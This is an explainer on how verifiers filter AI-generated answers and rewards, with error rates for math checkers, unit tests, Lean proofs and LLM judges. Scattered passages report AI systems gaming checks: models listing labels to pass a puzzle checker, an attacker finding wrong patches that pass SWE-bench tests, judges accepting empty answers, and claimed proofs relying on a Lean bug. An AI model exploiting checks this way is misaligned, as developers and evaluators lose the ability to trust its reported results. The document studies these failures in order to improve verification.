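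The compute needed for each surviving sample depends on the task and the solve rate. With verifier A, one survivor takes about 11 candidates at a solve rate of 0.20 and 56 at a solve rate of 0.02. Generating that many takes little compute when a solution is a few hundred tokens long, but it may be impractical when an agent works on each task for hours.

The false-accept rate has to be low relative to the share of correct answers. Wrong answers are rare among the survivors only if (1 − a)F is much smaller than aR. Verifier A met this condition at a solve rate of 0.20 but not at 0.02, although F was the same.

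Training data needs the second premise because drawing more samples reproduces any pattern in the false rejects at a larger scale. Leike's case doesn't need it, since one good proposal is enough, just as one halting program was. The fourth premise guards against the extreme case, in which the verifier rejects every correct answer to a whole class of problems.

The third premise was in dispute from the start. Leike himself thought it unlikely that people could avoid accepting any bad proposals, though he was more optimistic about people with AI assistance. Another participant gave a hypothetical case in which 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. Picking one at random would almost never yield a correct proposal, and choosing those that looked even better wouldn't help. Extra samples can make up for correct answers the verifier rejects, but they leave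 R/F unchanged, so they don't reduce the proportion of wrong answers among those it accepts.

### When wrong survivors outnumber correct ones

Feng and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the role of R/F precise in a simple setting. Write p for the generator's error rate, which is 1 − a. They define a breakdown point

p* = 1 / (1 + F/R).

A model trained on unlimited filtered data becomes as accurate as any model could be if p is below p*, and gets everything wrong if p is above p*.

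The breakdown point is the value of p at which half of the survivors are wrong. Correct survivors make up (1 − p)R of all candidates and wrong ones pF. Setting these equal gives p/(1 − p) = R/F, so the breakdown point is R/(R + F), or 1/(1 + F/R). Without a filter, R and F are both 1 and the breakdown point is 0.5. A perfect verifier has a breakdown point of 1, so it works with any generator that is sometimes right. Verifier A has a breakdown point of about 0.976, so it works only if the generator is right at least 2.4% of the time. For verifier B, the figures are about 0.905 and 9.5%.

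The switch from perfect to useless is so abrupt because of the theorem's assumptions. The task is to sort points into two equally common classes, and the generator supplies the class labels. With only two classes, each point has only one possible wrong label. The trained model is a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Correct and wrong labels push the boundary in opposite directions, and with unlimited data, whichever kind is in the majority fully determines the result. The theorem also assumes that the verifier treats the two classes alike and judges each example independently.

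Recall appears in the theorem only as part of the ratio. A verifier with R = 0.004 and F = 0.0001 has the same breakdown point as A, although it discards 99.6% of the correct answers. This argument for modest recall depends on the theorem's assumptions. With unlimited data, discarded answers can always be replaced. The points also lie in a space with so many dimensions that any two members of a class are about equally similar, so there is no unusual kind of example for the verifier to remove.

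Worked solutions to mathematics problems differ in both respects. Wrong answers to the same problem often disagree with one another, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most of the solutions that pass the filter are wrong. A real model could therefore tolerate more wrong solutions than the theorem predicts. But real problems also have unusual correct solutions that a filter can remove, and a developer would want much more than 51% of the dataset to be correct.

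With limited data the switch becomes gradual. In Feng and colleagues' simulations of the same two-class task, training on data selected by a perfect verifier worked as well as training on true labels. With the weakest verifier they tried, the model did best when trained on around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. Verifiers with a higher p* still produced better models.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

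Feng and colleagues next tested the breakdown point on their eigenvalue task, where the generator was a small model trained on 200,000 solved matrices. It gave one answer per matrix by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. Answers within 1% of the truth counted as correct, and 20.2% met that standard. The verifier accepted every correct answer and a fraction of the wrong ones. The researchers varied that fraction and trained new models from scratch on 1 to 10 million examples.

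Recall was therefore 1 throughout, and p* was 1/(1 + F). With F = 1, which means no filtering, even a model trained on 10 million examples was worse than the generator. With F = 0, accuracy was nearly double the generator's. In between, accuracy rose as F fell. With 10 million examples, the new model became more accurate than the generator when p* was about 0.65 (F of about 0.54).

At that point the verifier was accepting more than half of the wrong answers. By the precision formula, only about 32% of the surviving answers were correct, while the theorem requires half. Feng and colleagues say 0.65 is close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but an accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 0.80. A plausible explanation for the mismatch is that two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth, so more than half of the "wrong" ones were near misses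 from which the new model probably still learned something useful. A model trained on an opposite class label learns only the mistake. The theorem also describes a jump between perfect and useless performance, which is different from the point where the new model overtakes the generator.

The experiment is good evidence that lowering F helps and that a filter can still be useful when it accepts quite a few wrong answers. It had no false rejects, so it provides no evidence about their effect. Testing the effect of recall, the other term in the ratio, requires lowering it while keeping F fixed.

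A smaller comparison in the same paper is relevant to the tilt towards easy problems. The researchers trained models from scratch on 1 million examples chosen in different ways and scored them at a tolerance of 2%. Accuracy was 60.5% with unfiltered answers and 72.1% when wrong answers were rejected. The researchers also used beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once to produce a list of candidates for each matrix. Training on the most accurate of 50 candidates gave 84.0%.

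The beam search data was less clean, since for about one matrix in ten even the best of the 50 candidates missed the 2% tolerance. But it included an answer for every matrix, whereas rejection dropped those on which the generator's only attempt failed. Losing the harder matrices probably contributed to rejection's lower score, although the experiment didn't isolate that effect. Rejection can do much better with more data. In a larger run, Feng and colleagues generated 12 million answers, kept the roughly 20% that were within 1% of the truth, and trained a model that reached 95% at the 2% tolerance, compared with 67% for the generator.

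The second task was summarising news articles, where answers are not simply right or wrong. The generator was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. They scored each generated summary with Rouge-1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the professional summary. To calculate p*, they used this score in place of the verdict "correct", so a summary scoring 0.4 counted as 40% correct.

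The generator summarised all the articles, and the researchers kept an eighth, a quarter or half of the summaries in one of four ways:

- An oracle kept the summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores.
- The generator kept those that it assigned the highest probability.
- A fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, kept those that it assigned the highest probability.
- Random selection served as a baseline.

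The oracle was easily the best verifier, and a model trained on its top eighth even beat one trained on all the professional summaries. The generator's own selection also produced a model better than the generator, but selection by Llama-3 was about as good as chance, even though Llama-3 was the better writer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the generator favoured examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to Llama-2's output. The values of p* predicted this order before any training, which is the most useful result for a developer choosing between verifiers. Recall and false accepts varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

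### Choosing a threshold

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and the developer sets the threshold for accepting it. Raising the threshold lowers both R and F, because fewer correct and incorrect answers pass. Precision improves only if F falls by a larger proportion than R.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to show this. It plots the highest recall (R) a verifier can reach at each false-accept rate (F). A threshold that accepts everything sits at the top right, where R and F are both 1. Stricter thresholds lie further down and to the left, towards F = 0. The ratio R/F is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to the chosen point on the curve.

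Verifiers C and D below have invented error rates, and the solve rate is 0.20.

| Threshold | C: R and F | C: precision | D: R and F | D: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 69% | 0.90 and 0.10 | 69% |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.60 and 0.02 | 88% | 0.60 and 0.06 | 71% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.30 and 0.002 | 97% | 0.30 and 0.03 | 71% |

Verifiers C and D have the same recall and false-accept rate at the lenient threshold of 8. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers recall to 0.30 for both, but only C produces cleaner data. Almost all of C's survivors are then correct, though the developer needs about 16 candidates per survivor instead of four. For D, the change halves both recall and the false-accept rate, so the developer needs twice as many candidates to get data that is no cleaner.

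Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the limit of this process. They studied rejection sampling as a way to answer a single question, where the accuracy of the first accepted answer equals the verifier's precision and the average number of samples is 1/yield. If the curve starts at zero recall and has slope s there, then ever stricter thresholds bring precision towards

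as / (as + 1 − a).

This is the odds formula with s in place of R/F. Verifier D has a slope of 10 near zero, so at a solve rate of 0.20 no threshold can raise its precision above 71%. This kind of limit doesn't apply to a verifier that scores some correct answers higher than any wrong one. Its curve starts above zero, at a recall of R₀, and a threshold that accepts only those answers gives perfect precision but requires an average of 1/(aR₀) candidates per survivor.

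Dorner and colleagues also proved that good results at lenient thresholds don't predict good results at strict ones, because the two depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve and the shape of one end is little help in predicting the other. Their experiments support this. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a handful of questions, estimated the ROC curves of several language-model verifiers, and closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling. On a full test set of grade-school word problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at lenient thresholds but differently at stricter ones.

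A developer therefore has to measure F at the threshold the filter will use, which takes a lot of labelled data when F is small. At verifier C's strictest setting, 1,000 wrong answers would produce about two false accepts. That is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.002 from one of 0.004, a difference that greatly affects the precision of the finished dataset.

The same limit may apply to reinforcement learning. A common version maximises the reward minus β times the distance between the trained model and the original one. Dorner and colleagues showed that with a pass-or-fail reward, as β shrinks to zero, the best possible model approaches one that produces accepted answers, including wrong ones, in the same proportions as rejection sampling. Actual training may stop well short of that ideal. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis to the generator and finds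 that the ROC curve and the generator's coverage of good answers together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable reward.

How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, using a language model to score an agent's proposed fixes. With one attempt per bug, 32.5% of the fixes worked. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some working fixes and there was no second attempt. His method for choosing thresholds used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

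The method worked less well when it assumed the same R and F for every bug. It picked too strict a threshold for 16 attempts, and across all settings its choices averaged 2.4 percentage points below the best ones. Estimating R and F separately for each bug cut the shortfall to 0.3 points. The verifier was more lenient on easy bugs than on hard ones, a difference the average rates did not show.

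## How often verifiers for mathematics and code are wrong

The calculations so far took recall and the false-accept rate as given. In practice a developer has to measure them, because a filtering run provides only the yield. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. Someone has to determine which answers in a sample are actually correct.

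### Measuring recall and false accepts

A sample of accepted answers is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also takes a sample of rejected answers, because that is where the false rejects are. Suppose a verifier accepts 40,000 of 100,000 candidates. A reviewer checks 300 accepted answers and finds 6 wrong, then checks 300 rejected answers and finds 60 correct. Scaling both samples up gives these estimates:

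| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39,200 | 12,000 | 51,200 |
| Wrong | 800 | 48,000 | 48,800 |

Precision is 98%, recall is 39,200 of 51,200 (77%), and the false-accept rate is 800 of 48,800 (1.6%).

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were correct. This figure is easily confused with the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, which also depends on how many correct answers it accepted. If the checker had accepted three quarters of all candidates, and all of those were correct, its recall would have been about 89%, not 61.5%.

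Even if a sample contains no errors, the full set may contain some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n audited answers contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of n answers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. It takes 300 clean answers to bound the rate at 1% and 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. In the example, finding no errors among the 300 accepted answers would have meant that at most about 400 of the 40,000 were wrong, and that F was at most about 0.8%.

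The rule assumes that the audited answers are independent, but answers to the same problem are not. For example, the verifier may reject all of them if the answer key has an unusual format. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to one problem, though some of it may come from the problem's difficulty. At that correlation, by the standard formula for clustered samples, 800 answers to 100 problems would give about as much information as 170 answers to different problems. An audit that found no errors in all 800 would then put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.8% instead of 0.4%. A reviewer with limited time learns more by checking one answer to each of many problems.

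### How a verifier matches an answer to the key

A verifier with an answer key usually extracts the final answer from the solution, normalises its format, and tests whether it is equivalent to the key. An error at any of these steps can make the verifier reject a correct answer.

Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX, the standard markup language for mathematics, so that the verifier can extract it. If a solution ends "so the cook needs half a cup more" without a box, the verifier may have no answer to compare. Errors can also occur when the model uses the box in an unexpected way. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer was ten numbers, which the model gave correctly in two boxes of five. Two of three rule-based checkers rejected the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can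 shift scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 percentage points.

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, dollar signs and alternative LaTeX commands for the same fraction. After this step, "1/2" may match the same fraction written in LaTeX, but "0.5" usually still doesn't.

Whether a verifier accepts "0.5" for 1/2 depends on its equivalence test. A verifier that compares the two strings rejects it. One that converts both to decimals accepts it, as does one that uses computer algebra to check that their difference simplifies to zero. Numerical comparison needs a tolerance because many fractions have no exact decimal form. With a tolerance of 0.01%, a verifier accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 but rejects 0.333. Whether rejecting 0.333 is an error depends on whether the problem asked for an exact value.

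The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that combines these methods. It extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with the open-source library Math-Verify, and accepts it if the resulting string matches the key. Otherwise it runs the library's equivalence test. The developers found it crucial to put the key in a box as well, because parsing a bare key could change the mathematical expression. A verifier can therefore reject a correct answer because it parsed the key incorrectly.

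### Measured error rates in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the recall of three widely used answer-matching programs. The programs checked solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote for problems from four mathematics datasets and WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance.

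| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Average recall on the mathematics datasets was between 0.86 and 0.93. Precision was about 0.99 or higher on all of them and at least 0.98 on general science. These programs behave like the strict verifier in the earlier examples.

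Recognising many of the false rejects takes some mathematical knowledge. In one case the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. In another the reference answer was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the model wrote it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Recall is much lower for science, probably because the answers vary more in wording and units.

The Hugging Face verifier's recall also fell as the generator improved, averaging 0.92 for the two reasoning models tested and higher for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers are harder to match. False accepts can also rise with the generator's strength, as they did in Iyengar's comparison, so upgrading the generator can make an unchanged verifier less accurate.

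High precision on these datasets doesn't guarantee high precision on harder ones. The Hugging Face verifier's precision on Skywork-OR1 was 98.8%. If 60% of the solutions were correct, its false-accept rate was about 1.6%. With the same recall and false-accept rate on a dataset where 2% of solutions were correct, its precision would be only about 53%.

The labels behind these figures came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer was equivalent to the key. On 1,000 examples, it agreed closely with two human volunteers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But GPT-4o treated the key as correct, so the study couldn't detect errors in the keys. When a key is wrong, even a flawless comparison accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one. Such errors can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors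 in 62% of a sample of problems on writing database queries.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejects without labelling anything. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A verifier that rejects the rewritten answer must be wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting, some of which deliberately changed the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier configurations.

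| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation |
| String, numerical and algebraic tests in turn | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Under the default setting, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, adding a full stop after 1/2 turned an acceptance into a rejection. The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, and Math-Verify's plain-expression setting rejected 19.1%.

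The audit is mainly useful for finding faults to fix. For example, removing a trailing full stop before the comparison takes one line of code and raises recall without letting through any wrong answers. The percentages are not estimates of recall on real model output, because a verifier that can't handle a full stop inside the box rejects no correct answers for that reason if the model never puts one there. The four figures also come from somewhat different sets, since Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to support.

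It also found a kind of false accept that a random audit could easily miss. The configuration that tries three tests in turn accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so when the key is 10,000, the wrong answer 10,001 passes. This configuration accepted 16% of the wrong answers that differed from the key by one: all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller keys. The fault might never appear on a dataset of schoolbook sums, but on counting problems with large answers it would let through the off-by-one errors that people and models often make.

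### Why unit tests let bugs through

Unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected one, have a recall of 1 if they require only what the problem asks for. How many bugs they miss depends on which inputs they use. Suppose a bug affects 1% of possible inputs and the tester chooses inputs at random. The faulty program passes ten tests 90% of the time and 800 tests 0.03% of the time. Good testers need far fewer tests because they choose inputs that often expose bugs, such as a list of only negative numbers for a function that finds the largest number in a list.

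In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of problems that models solved within a set number of attempts fell by up to 19–29%. Those models are long out of date, but many of GPT-4o's wrong programs also passed the original tests in Iyengar's comparison.

Larger sets of tests can also have errors. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the model-written programs that an extended set rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, inspection showed that only about half of the programs on which the two sets disagreed in this way were wrong. Treating the extended tests as correct would therefore have overstated how many wrong programs the original tests accepted.

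The tests for larger software projects have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified, which Iyengar used, is a collection of 500 problems taken from real software bugs. A model solves a problem by writing a patch (a change to the project's code) that passes all the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures are the share of problems whose tests have a gap that a deliberate search can find. The share of ordinary wrong patches that pass may be much lower.

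METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of the software's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging means adopting it.) Maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed patches for 95 of the 500 problems, written by five AI models and by the original human developers. They judged many of the AI patches that passed the tests not good enough to merge. Maintainers can turn down working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project, so the gap between passing and merging doesn't measure how often the tests accept incorrect code. It is closer to the false-accept rate for a developer who wants training examples of good software engineering.

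### Tests that reject working code

Unit tests reject some correct solutions if they require anything the problem doesn't state, and many do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

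The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the problem didn't specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type annotations in Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test has run, as in the earlier example of the largest-number function.

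In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behaviour the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single missing case in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three separate issues with that function. Models that correctly fixed only the described issue therefore failed.

OpenAI chose the problems that were hardest for a strong model, so the 59.4% applies only to those problems. But about 82 of them were faulty, which means at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI's reviewers may have found more faults because they concentrated on problems where faults were likely.

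The best model still passed 97% of the problems by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model can pass an unreasonable test by guessing or remembering the author's choices. The benchmark comes from public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes.

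For a filter, this is worse than losing good patches at random. If such tests select the training data, they keep solutions the model remembered and reject equally good ones it worked out independently. Measuring precision would not reveal the problem, because the patches that pass may all be correct.

### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks each step of a proof and accepts almost no invalid proof of a formal statement, so F is close to 0 for formal proofs. But Lean can't assess solutions written in ordinary language. Used on them directly, it would reject every correct one, for a recall of zero, so its usefulness as a filter depends on their translation into Lean.

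Someone also has to translate the problem itself into a formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Its automated checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The rest include warnings that may prove harmless, and the variants repeat many of the same problems, so the total doesn't give an error rate.

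Some of the faults make a problem too easy. One original problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its translation leaves out the question about equality. Another is about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its translation assumes that no smaller number is a period, but its definition always counts 0 as a period. This is a contradiction, from which anything follows, so a proof of the translation shows nothing about the original problem.

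Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean, and a model may prove a claim that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Other faults make a problem impossible to solve. One collection took a problem about whole-number solutions of an equation from a source that had swapped two variables in the general solution. The statement is false, so Lean will reject every honest attempt to prove it.

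The checking software has also had faults. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for useful facts could report success without producing a theorem that Lean's kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues document that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Stricter checking can close other loopholes, for example by rejecting proofs that assume extra axioms.

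Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used Lean to check ordinary answers to mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. Their method needs no answer key:

1. The model being trained writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model translates the problem and this answer into a Lean statement, with up to eight attempts.
3. A third model checks whether the translation is faithful.
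4. A fourth model tries up to 16 times to prove the statement, and Lean checks each proof.

If a proof succeeds, every solution that reached the candidate answer receives a reward. The proof is new, so it confirms the answer but not the reasoning in those solutions.

On the training problems, the Lean verifier had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language model acting as judge. The Lean verifier was stricter, but its precision was still far below that of the answer-matching programs. If half of the candidate answers were correct, it would have accepted about 16% of the wrong ones, even though the kernel itself makes almost no mistakes. These errors probably come from the translation, since a wrong answer can have a valid proof if the problem is translated incorrectly. In a separate test on 500 problems, about 12% of the translations that the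 third model approved were unfaithful.

Recall depends on both translating problems into Lean and searching for proofs. With 16 attempts at a proof, the system confirmed 87.6% of correct answers to the 500 problems. With 64 attempts it confirmed 91.1%, but took about twice as long. Extra attempts can't help without a valid Lean statement to prove. The translator produced one for 95.4% of the 500 problems but only 66.7% of those from AIME 2025, a difficult competition. Recall there can't exceed about two thirds unless the generator rarely solves the untranslated problems. The verifier is thus weakest on hard problems, where the generator already produces few correct answers.

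The trained models still did well. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 35.40 with the Lean verifier and 35.56 with rewards based on the true answers. Two larger models did as well with Lean as with the true answers, or slightly better. But on problems where no proof succeeded, the method used a special reward that slightly penalised the most common answer and gave the other answers more credit the more common they were. When Chen and colleagues removed this and gave unproved answers no reward, which is closer to what a filter does, the smallest model's average fell to 33.48. The larger models' averages fell less and ended within a point of those from training on the true answers.

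### Why the author of the check matters

Answer checkers tend to produce false rejects and unit tests false accepts, largely because of what their writers fail to anticipate. A checker rejects a correct answer in any form its writer didn't list, while tests accept a program with a bug their writer overlooked. A Lean kernel accepts almost no invalid proofs but rejects all informal ones, and a system built around it inherits any errors in the formal statement, whether a person or a model wrote it.

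The SWE-bench audit shows that a verifier's type doesn't determine which way it errs. After surveying 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi concluded that the direction depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. For example, when researchers had a language model write additional tests to catch wrong solutions that existing tests accepted, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Rule-based verifiers usually err by rejecting correct answers, but they can also accept wrong ones. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer gave each example the right label. Some models learned to list the labels one by one, and the checker accepted this.

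Human-written tests have a different weakness. The tests in SWE-bench come from the same patches as the human fixes, so the people who wrote them already had one solution in front of them. Their tests can require a function name that seemed obvious to them, and a correct solution that uses another name then fails.

The easiest safeguard is to run the reference solution through the verifier. This would have caught the defective model-written tests, and it works for mathematics too. One widely used system accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, according to figures that Xin cites. But this check can't detect the fault in the test that imports `get_annotation`, because the author's patch contains a function with that name. Detecting that fault requires a correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen the author's patch.

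## Language models as verifiers

Many useful questions have no answer key, tests or formal statement, so a developer can have a language model judge each candidate answer instead. The model doesn't need answers in a fixed form, so it can accept "0.5" for "1/2" or a function with an unexpected name. But it can also accept a wrong answer because the reasoning looks sound, a mistake that a program comparing two strings can't make.

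### Four kinds of model verifier

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives a problem and a candidate answer, usually writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Judges tend to be lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on 500 problems from MATH, so R/F was only about 2.5. At a solve rate of 0.20, filtering with this judge would raise precision to just 38%. A developer can't raise the threshold on a single yes-or-no verdict, but can ask for a score out of ten or for several verdicts. Judges can also be led to accept empty or irrelevant answers.

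A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned to recognise good answers. Many are reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, so their strictness is easy to adjust. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) sets each reward model's threshold to accept a chosen share of the wrong answers in a calibration set, then measures recall and the false-accept rate on other problems. Some reward models accept few wrong answers but reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for an R/F of about 30. But the wrong answers in that test were artificial, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

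A model can also judge its own answers, so the developer doesn't need to find a second model. But a model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while checking.

A developer can filter solutions without a judge by having the generator answer each question many times and keeping the solutions that reach the most common final answer. Requiring a larger majority removes questions on which the model's answers are scattered, but it doesn't remove wrong answers that the model gives consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this failure in which the most common answer was wrong for about 26% of the MATH problems and 73% of the problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition.

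### Asking for several verdicts

A developer can run the lenient judge five times on each answer and keep only the answers that pass every time. How much this helps depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent across runs.

| Rule | Recall | False-accept rate | R/F | Precision at a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.84 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Five verdicts, independent errors | 0.41 | 0.004 | 97 | 96% |
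| Five verdicts, a tenth of wrong answers always pass | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4.1 | 51% |

If the errors are independent, giving up half the recall makes a poor judge an excellent filter. In the last row, the judge has the same error rates on a single verdict, but it always accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, so more verdicts cannot bring its false-accept rate below 0.10.

Using several different judges instead of one should help, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

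### The generation-verification gap

A developer who wants to know whether a model can usefully filter its own answers can measure this directly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap = J(generator after filtering) − J(generator),

where J is the average quality of the answers over all problems. If answers are simply right or wrong, J is accuracy. Filtering GPT 5.4's basketball scores would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%, a gap of 37 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the filter does no better than discarding answers at random.

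The gap is small for any generator that is nearly always right, since a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest possible improvement. If the basketball scores were a single problem, the relative gap would be 37/50, or 74%.

They measured both gaps on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per problem and having the model judge each one. The judging methods included the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. On mathematics problems, the relative gap for the written scores rose steadily, and roughly linearly, with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and for the smallest models it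 was zero or negative under nearly every judging method, even though those models solved some of the problems.

The gap was close to zero on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one point. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. The models also had to reject their own wrong guesses, which is probably harder than rejecting the ready-made false statements that Davidson and colleagues used.

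Even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out reliably. Completed Sudoku grids are easy to check, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions to four-by-four puzzles. Filtering did help the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, raising its accuracy from 9% to 26%.

As Song and colleagues raised the threshold for accepting an answer, the gap grew steadily with written scores, but with the probability of "Correct" it rose to a peak and then shrank. Every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other written score, so even the strictest threshold on those scores accepts a large group of answers. Keeping only answers that passed several kinds of judging worked better than using one kind. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single method and 3.7 with all three together.

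The gap also shrinks when a model trains on the answers it has accepted. Song and colleagues repeated this cycle with four Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school word problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at a similar rate for the models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on a single attempt improved, but the share of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in many attempts fell, which means its answers had become less varied. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training made it less likely to produce them. Such false rejects follow a pattern, and each round of training makes them harder to correct.

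After the first round, two of the models became more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, because fine-tuning had taught them to write answers in the required format. This part of the improvement did not come from verification, but a developer who measures only the trained model's score could mistake it for evidence of a good verifier.

### Better generators and harder problems

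When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, traced this to the two error rates. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers had no answer keys.

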